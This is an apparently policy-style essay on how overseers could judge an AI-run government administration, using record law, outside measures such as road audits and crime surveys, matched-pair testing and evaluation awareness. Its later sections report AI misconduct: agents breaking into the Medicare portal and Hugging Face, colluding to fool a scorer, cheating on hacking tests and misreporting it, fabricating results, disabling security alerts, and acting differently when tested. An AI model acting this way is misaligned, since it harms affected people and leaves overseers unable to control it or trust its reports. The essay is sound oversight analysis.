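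Auditors could use pairs of claims that differ only in the date of a payslip to find the mistake about late documents, and the same pairs can test the system's explanations. Suppose the system refuses 100 claims with late payslips and gives high income as the reason each time. A tester runs each claim again on a copy of the system, with the payslip on time and the income unchanged. If 30 refusals become approvals, lateness probably mattered in many of those cases, although the system never gave it as a reason. The tester should also run the original claims again, because these systems can give different answers to the same question. If 5 of the 100 unchanged claims are approved, the date probably accounts for about 25 of the 30.

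### What the law requires agencies to keep

The EU's AI Act requires AI systems it classes as high-risk to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. These include systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. Suppliers and the agencies that use their systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise.

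An amending law postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act's logging rules do not require anyone outside the agency and its supplier to hold a copy of the logs. Britain's backlog suggests that benefit appeals can take over a year, so an agency that kept logs for only six months could delete them before a tribunal heard the case.

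In the United States, an agency has to decide whether AI material counts as a federal record before it knows whether it must keep the material. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026), issued in August, explains that this depends on what the agency does with the material, such as relying on it in a decision or sharing it with others. Using AI does not in itself create a record. A refusal letter written by an AI system would almost certainly qualify. An audit trail that stays in the system might not, but it becomes a record if the agency captures it and uses it in an investigation.

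An overseer may need evidence from long before anyone thought of investigating, but agencies can dispose of non-records without the National Archives' approval. They may also destroy some records as soon as they have used them to create the next one. These might include an AI system's working notes once it has written the decision. Off-the-shelf AI software isn't a record, so an agency may not have to preserve the version that made a disputed decision, and auditors might be unable to rerun it.

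The guidance does contain a basis for keeping more, because the National Archives also tells agencies that their policies on AI records must make proper scrutiny by Congress possible. But each agency is mainly responsible for deciding what counts as a record. The guidance lists five common uses of AI, such as research, drafting and meeting summaries, and none involves a system that decides claims on its own.

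Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes that every agency action involving AI come with a "Model and System Dossier" covering the system's purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. If an update changed the system enough to amend the rule it applies, the agency would need a new legal process. Caputo also wants courts to check that agencies have audited their AI to a set standard. But if the AI administration wrote the dossier and ran the audit itself, both would be self-reports.

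### When courts presume that computers work

An overseer also has to decide who should have to prove that a record is right or wrong. Until 2000, anyone who wanted to use a computer-produced document in a criminal case in England and Wales had to prove that the computer was working properly, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*. Since then, courts there have presumed that it was, unless there is evidence to the contrary.

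Mason explains in *The presumption that computers are reliable* that it should in principle take little to rebut this presumption, after which the party relying on the document has to prove that it is sound. In practice, the evidence needed to do so is often inside a system that the other side controls. The Post Office had argued for the change in the law, according to Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*, and later used the presumption in its Horizon prosecutions.

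The Ministry of Justice asked for views on reform in January 2025. It worried that having to prove that every device worked would slow down trials, and suggested that the law might treat text messages differently from evidence that software generates. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed restoring the old requirement, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). By March, peers expected the government to change court procedure instead and leave the presumption in place. Baroness Kidron called this a "quick fix" and asked how people could challenge a computer's evidence without proper access to the system that produced it, according to Parallel Parliament. In September the page for the ministry's consultation, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), still listed it only as closed.

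A proposed American rule would put more of the burden on whoever offers the evidence. In August 2025 a committee of the federal judiciary published a draft Rule 707 for comment. It covers machine output offered without an expert witness, when a person giving the same conclusion would have to qualify as an expert. The party offering it would have to show that the output rests on sufficient data and reliable methods, and that the system applied those methods reliably to the facts. The rule could apply to an AI system's analysis of why refusals rose. It would probably not cover a simple entry that no payslip arrived, which a court could admit as an ordinary business record.

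None of these rules binds a minister deciding whether to remove the administration. But a minister who presumed the administration's records were correct would put its critics in much the same position as the subpostmasters. It would be fairer to ask the administration to support its records with evidence, because it has access to the systems that made them.

### Who holds the records?

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government found out 83 days later, when OpenAI told it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the delay and said an investigation would also look into why the government's own systems had not detected the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

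*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Tom Williams, Information Age, 2026) gives a more detailed timeline, drawn from documents the government gave to parliament in November. Someone had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of public models, to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body. Early on 19 June it got into the Medicare portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs, but did not email the agency responsible, Services Australia, until 10 September.

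The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. On 15 September the agency's staff confirmed that the portal had the weakness OpenAI described. This showed that the break-in was possible, but not what the agent had done once inside. OpenAI told the agency that its model had read parts of some program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records. That finding is only as reliable as OpenAI's own logs, unless investigators can compare them with records from the portal's server.

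OpenAI reported its own agent's misconduct and offered supporting evidence, which was valuable, but the company decided when to report it. In *AI agents enter government, putting identity and accountability to the test*, McMullen argues that governments investigating such incidents need records they hold themselves, which auditors should be able to verify without relying on the agent or its supplier. She runs a company that sells security infrastructure for AI agents, so she has an interest in this conclusion, but the Australian timeline supports it.

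Government-held records wouldn't be enough for a removal decision, because the administration is the part of the government that keeps them. In the Australian case, the company had records of what its agent did and the agency ran the server that the agent entered, so investigators could look for discrepancies. If the same AI systems had run both, they could have written matching accounts.

An audit office or national archive could hold a separate copy. It would need to receive each record as the administration wrote it, and the administration should not be able to change or delete what it had sent. If storing every file were too expensive or intrusive, the outside body could keep only the fingerprints. Investigators could use these to detect later changes, but not to recover a file the administration had destroyed.

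## Which government functions can be judged without the administration's records?

An overseer who can't rely on an administration's files can look for effects of its work that other people can measure. An engineer can dig a hole in a road and see how much gravel is there without relying on the invoices. Outsiders would find it much harder to judge whether social workers were right to leave a child with her parents.

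### Wilson's four types of agency

In *Bureaucracy*, the political scientist James Q. Wilson (1989) sorted agencies by whether their managers can observe the work staff do (outputs), what it achieves (outcomes), both or neither. Managers of a *production agency* can observe both. For example, a manager in an office that pays retirement pensions can count the payments and check that pensioners received the right amounts. Managers of a *procedural agency* can observe only outputs. Officers in a peacetime army can watch soldiers train without knowing whether the training would win a war.

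In a *craft agency*, managers can see results but not the work. A commander in wartime can't follow each soldier through a battle, but can see whether the army took the town. In a *coping agency*, managers can see neither. A police chief doesn't know what most patrol officers are doing at a given moment and can't easily tell how much crime they prevent. An agency's type can depend on circumstances. In Vietnam, a war without clear front lines, American commanders could not see whether they were winning and relied on body counts.

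Wilson asked what an agency's managers can see, but the overseer of an AI administration needs to know what outsiders can see. A pension manager can look up every payment, whereas an outsider has to ask pensioners or their banks. An outsider who digs into a finished road can learn as much about it as a manager can. Detailed logs could make almost any AI-run agency look like a production agency to its managers, who could look up each step in each case, but the administration would have written those logs itself.

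### Ten functions seen from outside

The delays and costs in this table are rough judgements.

| Function | Outside measure | Delay and cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pensions | Bank statements and work histories from a sample of older people | Months; moderate | Mistakes where a work history is incomplete |
| Roads | Samples of the road's materials, and local prices | Months; moderate | Who got the jobs, and whether anyone needed the road |
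| Air quality | Monitors that a university runs | Hours to days; low once installed | Which factory caused the pollution |
| Vaccination | Household survey that checks vaccination cards | A year or more; high | Children with lost cards, and places interviewers can't reach |
| Schooling | Household survey of attendance, and tests that outsiders set and mark | A year or more; high | Skills the tests don't cover |
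| Policing | Survey of crime victims | One to two years; high | Homicide, crimes against businesses, wrongful arrests |
| Property tax assessment | Sale prices compared with the values used for tax | Months; low | Homes that rarely sell |
| Child protection | Hospital records of injuries, and fresh assessments by outside social workers | Months to years; high | Hidden abuse, and whether a child in care would have been safe at home |
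| Procurement | Market prices of the same goods | Days to months; low for standard goods | Purchases nobody needed, and goods with no market price |
| Intelligence | Whether predicted events happen | Often years; low | Threats that somebody averted after a warning |

Pensioners' bank statements would be better evidence of what they were paid than their memories. Economists compared what New Yorkers told interviewers about government food assistance with official records and found that people often gave the wrong amount. According to the World Economic Forum's *What is affecting the quality of US household surveys?* (2015), these mistakes damaged the survey more than the other two problems the economists studied combined.

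The economists treated the government's records as the truth, which an overseer judging an AI administration could not safely do. If pensioners remembered receiving less than the files showed, they might have forgotten some payments, or the agency might have underpaid them. Their bank statements would usually show which had happened.

### Physical traces

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) measured what Indonesian villages had actually built with public money. It covered 608 villages in Java that were about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. Village officials had to account for the whole grant, typically about $8,800, so their accounts balanced whether or not anyone had stolen anything.

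Once the roads were finished, engineers dug ten 40-centimetre-square holes at random points in each one and measured the materials. Surveyors collected prices from suppliers and asked workers about their pay. Some sand and rock always disappears during construction, so Olken's team also built four short test roads to estimate normal losses. Suppose a village reported buying 100 cubic metres of rock and the engineers found 70. If 10% normally disappears, the village had probably used about 78, and about 22 were missing.

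On average, 24% of reported spending was missing. Villages usually had about a 4% chance of a government audit, but before construction began, Olken had randomly chosen some to be told that auditors would definitely check their project. This reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points, though almost 20% was still missing in those villages. The auditors mostly reported procedural faults and rarely found evidence that could prove theft.

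In other randomly chosen villages, Olken sent hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials explained their spending. Attendance rose by about 40%, but missing spending did not measurably fall overall. Less wage money disappeared, probably because workers had a strong reason to check their own pay. But materials made up about three-quarters of spending, and the invitations had no effect on how much of them went missing.

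An AI system that kept a road agency's books could write flawless invoices without changing how much gravel was in the road. The villagers also didn't know the engineers were coming, so nobody had time to prepare, as with the back-checks in Gujarat. Market prices can provide a similar check on what a government buys or sells, as they did on inflation in Cavallo's price index. Olken cites a study that compared what Iraq received for its oil under a United Nations programme with the world price.

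Satellites provide a much cruder measure of a whole economy. Places usually become brighter at night as they grow richer, and a government can't easily fake this. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, used night lights to test whether autocracies exaggerate their growth. Leaving out terms for each country and year, his method estimates an equation like

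ln(GDP) = β ln(light) + γ (autocracy × ln(light)).

Here β is how strongly reported GDP rises with light in a democracy, and γ is the extra rise in an autocracy. With invented values of 0.3 for β and 0.1 for γ, a 10% increase in light would go with reported growth of about 3% in a democracy and 4% in an autocracy. If autocracies reported honestly, and light followed economic growth in the same way everywhere, γ would be zero.

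Martinez used data from 184 countries for 1992 to 2013, according to a summary by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute. He estimated that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35%, so they would report a true rate of 2% as 2.7%.

Differences in how autocracies' economies use light don't seem to explain the gap. In an earlier draft, from April 2018, Martinez tested explanations such as industry, urbanisation and access to electricity, and none accounted for it. The gap was larger in the year before an election. It also appeared in investment and government spending, which statisticians calculate from the government's own data, but not in exports or imports, which trading partners also record. It is hard to think of an innocent reason for the gap to appear only in figures that outsiders can't check.

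The method is much less useful for judging a single government. Henderson, Storeygard and Weil concluded in *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space* (2012) that even where national accounts are poor, the best estimate of growth gives roughly equal weight to the official figure and the lights. If the official figure were 5% and the lights suggested 3%, the best estimate would be about 4%. Gibson, Alimi and Boe-Gibson also criticise economists in *Lost in Translation?* (2025) for misunderstanding how coarse the older satellite images are. Martinez used these older images, though their coarseness probably matters less for a whole country than for a town.

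### Asking households

Interviewers can ask parents whether their children go to school, and the school's funding doesn't depend on the answer. Sandefur and Glassman (2015), in *The Political Economy of Bad Data*, compared African governments' records with 46 household surveys from 21 countries and found that school enrolment rose by about a third more in the official records, a difference of 3.1 percentage points. There was no such bias outside Africa, according to the Center for Global Development's *Why African Stats Are Often Wrong*.

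The timing suggests that schools inflated their enrolment figures to collect more funding. The gap between records and surveys was 2.4 points before countries abolished school fees, and it grew by about 10 points afterwards. In Kenya and Rwanda, two of the worst cases, the figures diverged when central government began paying schools a grant for each pupil. A school with 450 pupils that reported 500 could collect grants for 50 children who weren't there. Schools were misleading their own governments, and a central AI system could be misled in the same way if it compiled reports from local systems without checking them.

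Governments misled their donors about vaccination. In 2000 GAVI, an international vaccine fund, offered governments a fixed payment for each additional child immunised against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, and relied on the governments' own reports to count them. Sandefur and Glassman estimated that this arrangement led governments to overstate coverage by 5% across 41 African countries.

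The World Health Organization and UNICEF, the UN children's agency, compare governments' vaccination figures with other evidence and adjust them. In 1999 their average adjustment for low-income countries was less than one percentage point, but by 2017 they were cutting these countries' figures by an average of six points. The reason is unclear, according to the Center for Global Development's *Routine Vaccination Data Is Becoming Systematically Biased Toward Optimism*. Governments may have begun to exaggerate more, or the two organisations may have become stricter.

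Crime surveys allow a longer-running comparison. In England and Wales, interviewers ask people aged 16 or over about crimes they suffered in the previous 12 months and whether the police came to know about them. Statisticians divide the number of comparable crimes the police recorded by the survey's estimate of how many the police knew about. The Police Foundation's *Crime is up* (2018) explains that a ratio of 0.8 means the police recorded eight crimes for every ten they knew about.

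In the year to March 2003 the police recorded 3.2 million such crimes and the survey estimate was 4.1 million, according to the Office for National Statistics (ONS), so the ratio was 0.78. The ratio then fell gradually for most of a decade. Full Fact's *Q&A* (2013) noted that since 2006/07 recorded crime had fallen twice as fast as comparable crime in the survey. The ONS listed five possible causes, including performance targets, tighter budgets and a lack of regular independent checks, but could not say which was responsible. The police inspectorate later examined more than 8,000 reports of crime to find out how many had gone unrecorded, according to HMIC's *Victims let down by poor crime-recording*.

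Police forces then improved their recording, from 67% of the violent crimes they should have recorded in 2014 to 90% in 2021. This made recorded crime rise for several years, while the survey estimate generally continued to fall. A minister who saw only the police figures might have blamed the police for a rise that was largely due to better recording.

By the year to March 2024 the ratio was 1.63, so the police appeared to be recording far more crimes than they knew about. The ONS attributes much of this to the survey, which excludes businesses and children under 16, limits how many repeat incidents count, and misses a lot of domestic violence. When the ONS adjusted for differences affecting violent crime, the ratio rose from 0.51 in the year to March 2016 to 1.01 in the year to March 2020, which is consistent with the improvement in recording.

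A change in the gap between two measures is often easier to interpret than the size of the gap, provided that neither measure has changed its coverage. Such changes are still hard to detect for rare events. For robbery in 2024, the estimated ratio between the two measures was 1.92, with a margin of error from 1.22 to 4.53, so even a large change in recording might not have been visible.

### When an outcome has many causes

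An overseer can measure an outcome accurately and still not know what caused it. Suppose independent interviewers estimate how many people go hungry because they can't afford food. The total is usually around 2,000,000, and rents, wages and prices cause yearly changes that are normally distributed with a standard deviation of about 100,000. If the benefits agency wrongly refuses 20,000 more people and all of them go hungry, the increase is only a fifth of a standard deviation.

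Hunger would rise by at least 20,000 in about 42% of years when the agency didn't drift and 50% of years when it did. An overseer who thought there was a 10% chance of drift should therefore raise that to only about 12% after seeing such a rise. Hunger could also fall despite drift if wages were growing quickly.

A comparison group can remove much of this variation. Suppose a neighbouring country had a similar economy but ran its benefits differently. If changes in hunger in the two countries normally differed by only about 5,000, an extra 20,000 would stand out. The comparison of hospital waits in the four parts of the United Kingdom used the same idea. Olken could go further and attribute the fall in missing spending to the audits, because he had chosen at random which villages to audit.

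A government could introduce AI systems in randomly chosen districts first and leave the others unchanged. Once the same systems ran every district, there would be no unchanged districts left for comparison, and a nationwide fault would be harder to distinguish from a bad year.

If outsiders decided a sample of refused claims afresh, rents and wages would not affect the result, but the outsiders would need a list of claimants that didn't come from the agency.

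### Drift that leaves totals unchanged

An administration can treat people unfairly without changing any total. Suppose it has 1,000 hardship grants to award, and 2,000 people with equally strong claims apply, half from each of two towns. A fair system would give each town about 500 grants. If the administration gave one town 800 and the other 200, the number of grants and the amount spent would be the same, and total hunger across the two towns might be too.

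Olken found a related problem in Indonesia, where officials who expected an audit gave more of the project jobs to their relatives. No one could have discovered this from the holes dug in the road, because the gravel would have been the same whoever laid it.

To detect favouritism, outsiders have to compare people whose claims are equally strong. If the agency approved 70% of such claims from one group and 66% from another, outsiders would need about 2,100 cases from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test. They would also have to know which groups to compare. Surveys usually record age, sex and region, but an AI system might favour applicants for something no survey covers, such as how they phrase an application.

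### Who will run the surveys and sensors?

Outside measures can lose their independence if AI systems take them over too. Some human interviewers invent whole interviews. *How Worried Should We Be?* (Castorena, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) examines this problem in political science. But interviewers who cheat separately are unlikely to make the same mistake as the agency they are helping to check.

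An AI interviewer might well misreport what people tell it. If a claimant says that her payslip arrived late, for example, it might record that she supplied no evidence, and the survey would then support the agency's false account of her case. Survey organisations have an incentive to use AI because interviews are expensive. Air monitors have a similar weakness if software decides which readings are faulty, because it could discard real peaks in pollution. Keeping recordings of interviews, unprocessed readings and physical samples would let somebody else repeat the analysis.

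Outside evidence can also disappear as governments hand over more functions. Hospital records are a check on child protection only if the same administration doesn't run the hospitals, and sale prices are a check on property tax only if it doesn't keep the register of sales. A ministry that hands over one function could therefore unintentionally remove the evidence another ministry needs to judge its own systems.

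### Functions with no adequate outside measure

In child protection, outsiders can see only some of the mistakes. Suppose social services receive reports about 1,000 children, of whom 50 would be seriously injured if they stayed at home. One system takes 100 children into care, including 40 of those 50, and the other 10 are injured. A second system takes 400 into care, including 48 of the 50, and only two are injured.

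Hospital records would make the second system look much better, but it also took 352 children from homes where they would have been safe, compared with 60 for the first. Nobody can count those children, because nobody can observe what would have happened if they had stayed at home. An overseer who relied on injury records might miss, or even welcome, a system's drift towards taking too many children into care.

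Intelligence work is also hard to judge. If analysts warn of an attack and it doesn't happen, they may have been wrong, or the warning may have helped to prevent it. Major attacks are rare, so an overseer could wait years for a clear test. In asylum cases, officials seldom learn what happened to people they sent home, and in diplomacy nobody knows what a different approach would have achieved.

Managers who can't see results often judge staff by whether they followed procedure. Underbelly's *Wilson on Bureaucracy Belated Review* (2013) quotes Wilson's observation that police chiefs rarely lost their jobs because crime rose, but could easily lose them if officers beat a prisoner or failed to answer a call. An AI administration could probably follow procedures more consistently than human staff. It could complete every form and meet every deadline while its judgement about which children were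 in danger steadily worsened.

Outsiders can still test that judgement against their own. Experienced social workers could visit a random sample of families, including some the system had decided not to investigate, without seeing its files or conclusions. If two of them reached the same conclusion in 80% of cases, and the system agreed with them in 78%, there would be little sign of a problem. If the system's agreement with them fell to 65% two years later while their agreement with each other stayed at 80%, the overseer would have good reason to suspect drift.

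This comparison would show that the system's judgement had moved away from that of human professionals, but not who was right. It would also require enough practising social workers, so a government handing over the work would have to keep them on or arrange for another body to employ them. Without them, an overseer would have only the system's own account and a few visible tragedies to go on, and the decision to keep or remove the system would rest largely on the overseer's earlier beliefs.

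## Does it matter that the administration is an AI?

Almost every check described so far would also work on an agency with human staff. But AI systems differ from civil servants in some ways that could make an administration easier to examine and others that could make it harder.

Caputo makes the optimistic case. When a human examiner refuses a disability claim, nobody can verify that her stated reasons are the real ones, and psychologists have found that people often can't report accurately what influenced their own judgements. An overseer can copy an AI system, run it again on chosen cases and inspect some of its internal workings. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) adds that AI systems leave extensive logs and that AI agents can be monitored continuously, which people would not accept for themselves. An AI system also has no promotion to seek or pension to protect.

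On the pessimistic view, an AI administration may have no staff to notice and report faults. It can produce convincing paperwork with almost no effort, and it may behave differently when it recognises a test.

### Matched pairs of claims

Using paired claims that differ in a single fact, as suggested earlier, is called a *matched-pair test*. Suppose a tester prepares 400 pairs in which one claim's payslip arrives the day before the deadline and the other's arrives the day after. The delay should make no difference under the law in this example.

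| | Late claim approved | Late claim refused |
|---|---|---|
| **On-time claim approved** | 290 | 46 |
| **On-time claim refused** | 4 | 60 |

The 350 pairs with matching decisions don't show whether lateness had an effect. If it had none, the other 50 would split roughly evenly by chance, and 46 or more refusals of the late claim would occur less than once in a billion such tests. The late claims had 42 more refusals than the on-time ones, so lateness raised the refusal rate by about 10.5 percentage points.

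Economists have tested employers in a similar way, with job applications that differ only in the applicant's name. But a caseworker who saw both claims in a pair would probably notice that they were nearly identical, so the tester would have to give them to two caseworkers, who might disagree for reasons unrelated to the difference between the claims.

A tester with a copy of the system could also change 30 facts, one at a time, in each of 400 past claims. This would take 12,000 reruns, and the tester would not need to suspect lateness in advance. If the tester flagged any result that chance would produce one time in 20, one or two of the 30 facts would probably be false alarms.

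Caputo suggests running the same set of cases before and after an update, and using interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal calculations, to see whether its reasoning has shifted. This could reveal drift soon after it begins. A human agency has no equivalent, because it can't restore its caseworkers to how they worked a year ago.

Since a copy can't correct false entries in the administration's files, some pairs should go in the way a claimant's documents would.

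### When the system recognises a test

Suppose the system recognises 60% of the pairs as tests and decides all of those lawfully. The tester would then measure an effect of 4.2 points instead of 10.5. They would find the fault but think it less than half as serious as it is. If the system recognised every pair, it would pass the test.

Researchers call this ability *evaluation awareness*. By 2025 they had found that leading models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use much better than chance, according to *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026). The paper distinguishes between recognising a test, saying so, and acting on it. Later measurements differ widely depending on which one researchers count.

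*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested in about 9% of transcripts from one alignment evaluation. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found extremely low rates in other tests, but warned that models probably sometimes recognise a test without writing it down. Anthropic has also looked for internal signs that a model treated a situation as a test and let this affect a choice. It found them in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5, according to a forum post by cheema, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). These percentages can't be compared directly with the 9%, which counts only what the model wrote. The post objects that Anthropic barely estimated how far recognition changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

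A model that recognizes it is being tested can look worse than it is. In November 2026 the OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar real programming work. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the models' reasoning mentioned being tested in 57–84% of test runs and 5–24% of real ones. Yet all six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Test runs succeeded 61% of the time when the model correctly guessed the test's purpose, and 23% of the time when it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions. The test and real cases matched only approximately, and six models is a small sample.

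A benefits system might similarly become more lenient if it interpreted a late payslip as a test of fairness, and harsher if it interpreted the payslip as a test of fraud detection. The overseer would not know which way to correct the result.

Other evidence on behaviour is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who found that recognising a test had little effect on the answers of models that anyone can download. Aranguri and Bloom found that recognising a test made one such model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more often on a safety test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026) reports a newer result, from a quick experiment that its author, peralice, calls very tentative. Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, took a shortcut in 34% of runs on a task designed to tempt it. When the instructions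 mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For Fable 5.1, released two months earlier, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%.

More realistic tests help, up to a point. OpenAI found that when it improved a model's results on tests built from real incidents, the model also behaved more safely in use. But it has also warned that a model can spot a replay of real conversations if the simulated parts are inconsistent, according to Infobae. Keeping the way the tests work secret also matters. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes an experiment in which models trained on documents about how safety tests work scored as safer, without mentioning that they were being tested.

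An overseer could also study real decisions, where there would be no test for the system to recognise. If an outside office date-stamped documents, the overseer could compare claims whose payslips arrived just before the deadline with claims whose payslips arrived just after. People who miss deadlines may differ from those who meet them, but a sudden jump in refusals at the deadline would be hard to explain except by the lateness itself.

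### Models that misreport their own work

An AI system can give a false account of what it did, even though it has no career to protect. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave five models hacking exercises with rules about what they could do: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. The institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported in July 2026 that all five tried to cheat at least some of the time. GPT-5.4 did so 14.1% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

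When the testers asked the models about their cheating afterwards, the models did not reliably admit it, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. More capable models did not cheat more often, which suggests that how developers train a model affects cheating more than how capable the model is.

False accounts can also be persuasive. Fable 5.2's descriptions of its solutions seemed so honest to peralice that the software that had marked the solutions as cheating looked faulty. But the code used slightly different numbers from the descriptions, which changed what the solutions did. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a similar problem in a biology laboratory, where a task that an agent appeared to have completed could turn out to rest on a shortcut or misaligned data. Passi and Singh add that reliable agents can be harder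 to supervise, because people stop looking for mistakes.

METR's review of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, published in May 2026, documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents had fabricated results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. These are collected cases, so they don't show how often agents act this way. Most of the evidence comes from programming and hacking, and the rates could be quite different for benefit claims.

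A system can also weaken oversight by mistake. Infobae describes a case in which a user told an OpenAI agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent interpreted the instruction as covering security alerts and switched them off.

The testers caught these false accounts by comparing them with code or logged actions, which supports the optimistic view. But *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) notes that some warning signs appear only across many cases. Each refusal over a late payslip would look routine in the log, and an overseer would have to compare thousands of them to see the pattern. The American standards agency NIST (2026) says that methods for monitoring AI systems in use are still at an early stage.

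### Losing the people who might speak up

Insiders such as the retired doctor in Phoenix and the British constable helped expose several of the failures described earlier. But human insiders often stay silent for years. Fujitsu's engineers knew of errors in Horizon while the Post Office was prosecuting subpostmasters, and Colonel Hawkins testified about enemy strength in Vietnam more than 15 years after he privately rejected the official estimate.

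Suppose 500 caseworkers know that the agency is wrongly refusing people over late documents, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of telling an outsider. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one speaks up is 39% within a year and 92% within five years. Both figures would be much lower if they all feared the same manager. So a large staff is a valuable source of warnings, though a slow and unreliable one.

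Five hundred copies of one model are a poor substitute for 500 people, because the copies would probably all make the same mistake about late documents and detect nothing to report. A few of the people would probably know the law or listen to a claimant who did.

Anthropic disclosed in May 2025 that Claude Opus 4 would often take bold action, which could include emailing the police or the press, in tests where it found serious wrongdoing by its users, had suitable tools and had been told to take initiative. A government could give its AI systems a channel to an inspector general, which might be more dependable than relying on frightened employees to speak up. But the systems might accuse people on incomplete evidence, and a model that reports a user's fraud might not report a fault it shares with its own copies.

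The first warning may therefore come from someone the administration has harmed. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI took at least a week after the first misbehaviour to realise that its own models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder.

### What 25 experts expect

Some of the advantages of examining an AI may not last. *Loss of Oversight*, a study by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues that the AI Security Institute published in May 2026, draws on interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, government, charities and universities. It concludes that today's oversight depends on features of AI systems that are likely to erode. It identifies more than 20 ways this could happen, though any particular one is uncertain.

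The most useful evidence at present is the reasoning that models write out as they work. Developers could lose it if training makes the text less informative, or if new designs let models reason in internal states that people can't read. Tests also become less informative as models get better at recognising them. People can still monitor only a system's actions, but this works best when harmful actions are obviously harmful, and a wrongful refusal looks much like a correct one.

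Changes in memory could make reruns less useful. Current systems store memories as text, which an auditor can read. Future systems might store them as strings of numbers, or keep adjusting their weights between sessions. The copy an auditor tested in March would then differ from the system deciding claims in June. Methods for reading a model's internal workings could compensate for some of these losses, but they are not yet mature enough.

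The experts disagreed about whether hidden reasoning will replace written reasoning, and whether training models to be honest will work outside the training environment. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* also stresses that existing methods largely work well on today's systems. But Taylor adds that faults a model is not aware of are usually much harder to catch than deliberate misbehaviour, which matters for the late-documents mistake.

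The study makes four main recommendations. Developers should combine several kinds of monitoring, so that they can still detect problems if one fails. They should measure and forecast the features their safety claims rely on, so that they notice if a claim stops being true. They should preserve what already works by keeping reasoning and memory in text, excluding some monitoring signals from training, and storing logs that allow others to reproduce an incident. They should also fund research on replacements, such as training models to admit misconduct.

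These were mostly forecasts, but some evidence has followed. In September 2026, Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* described GPT-6 Astra as better than earlier models at avoiding monitoring. In December, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that the institute's tests of unreleased models indicated that several of the features that make it possible to monitor AI systems were weakening.

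### Access to arrange before the handover

An overseer with the right access could examine today's AI systems more thoroughly than it could examine any human workforce. Without that access, the overseer would probably find an AI administration harder to judge than a human one, because it would have the administration's paperwork but few people to question about it.

Testing with matched pairs requires the least access. An audit office needs legal authority to submit invented claims, but not the administration's cooperation. The other advantages depend on what outsiders already hold. To rerun past decisions, outsiders need the version of the system that made those decisions, its instructions, and the documents it received. They also need their own copy of the logs, and the model's weights if they want to examine its internal workings.

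METR wants independent investigators of serious incidents to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder. It expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, even with that access. A minister who didn't ask for the access until they suspected drift would also have to negotiate with a supplier that might lose the contract over the findings.

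## Can other AI systems do the checking?

An AI administration would write far more than its overseers could read. If the benefits agency's systems produced 20 pages of notes and logs for each of its 1,000,000 decisions, a person reading a page a minute would need about 200 years of working time to finish one year's files. Other AI systems could read them in days, so overseers will probably use them. But an AI checker can make the same mistakes it is looking for, as the agency's own quality check did with late documents.

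### Six days with 1,300 transcripts

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit weaknesses in software. About 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were accidentally impossible to complete honestly, and they were looking for ways to fool the automated scorer.

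In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they learned during three visits to OpenAI's offices, totaling six days. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, along with a copy of the agents' messages. It also set the dates the investigation covered, limited it to seven agreed questions, and could remove non-public information from the report.

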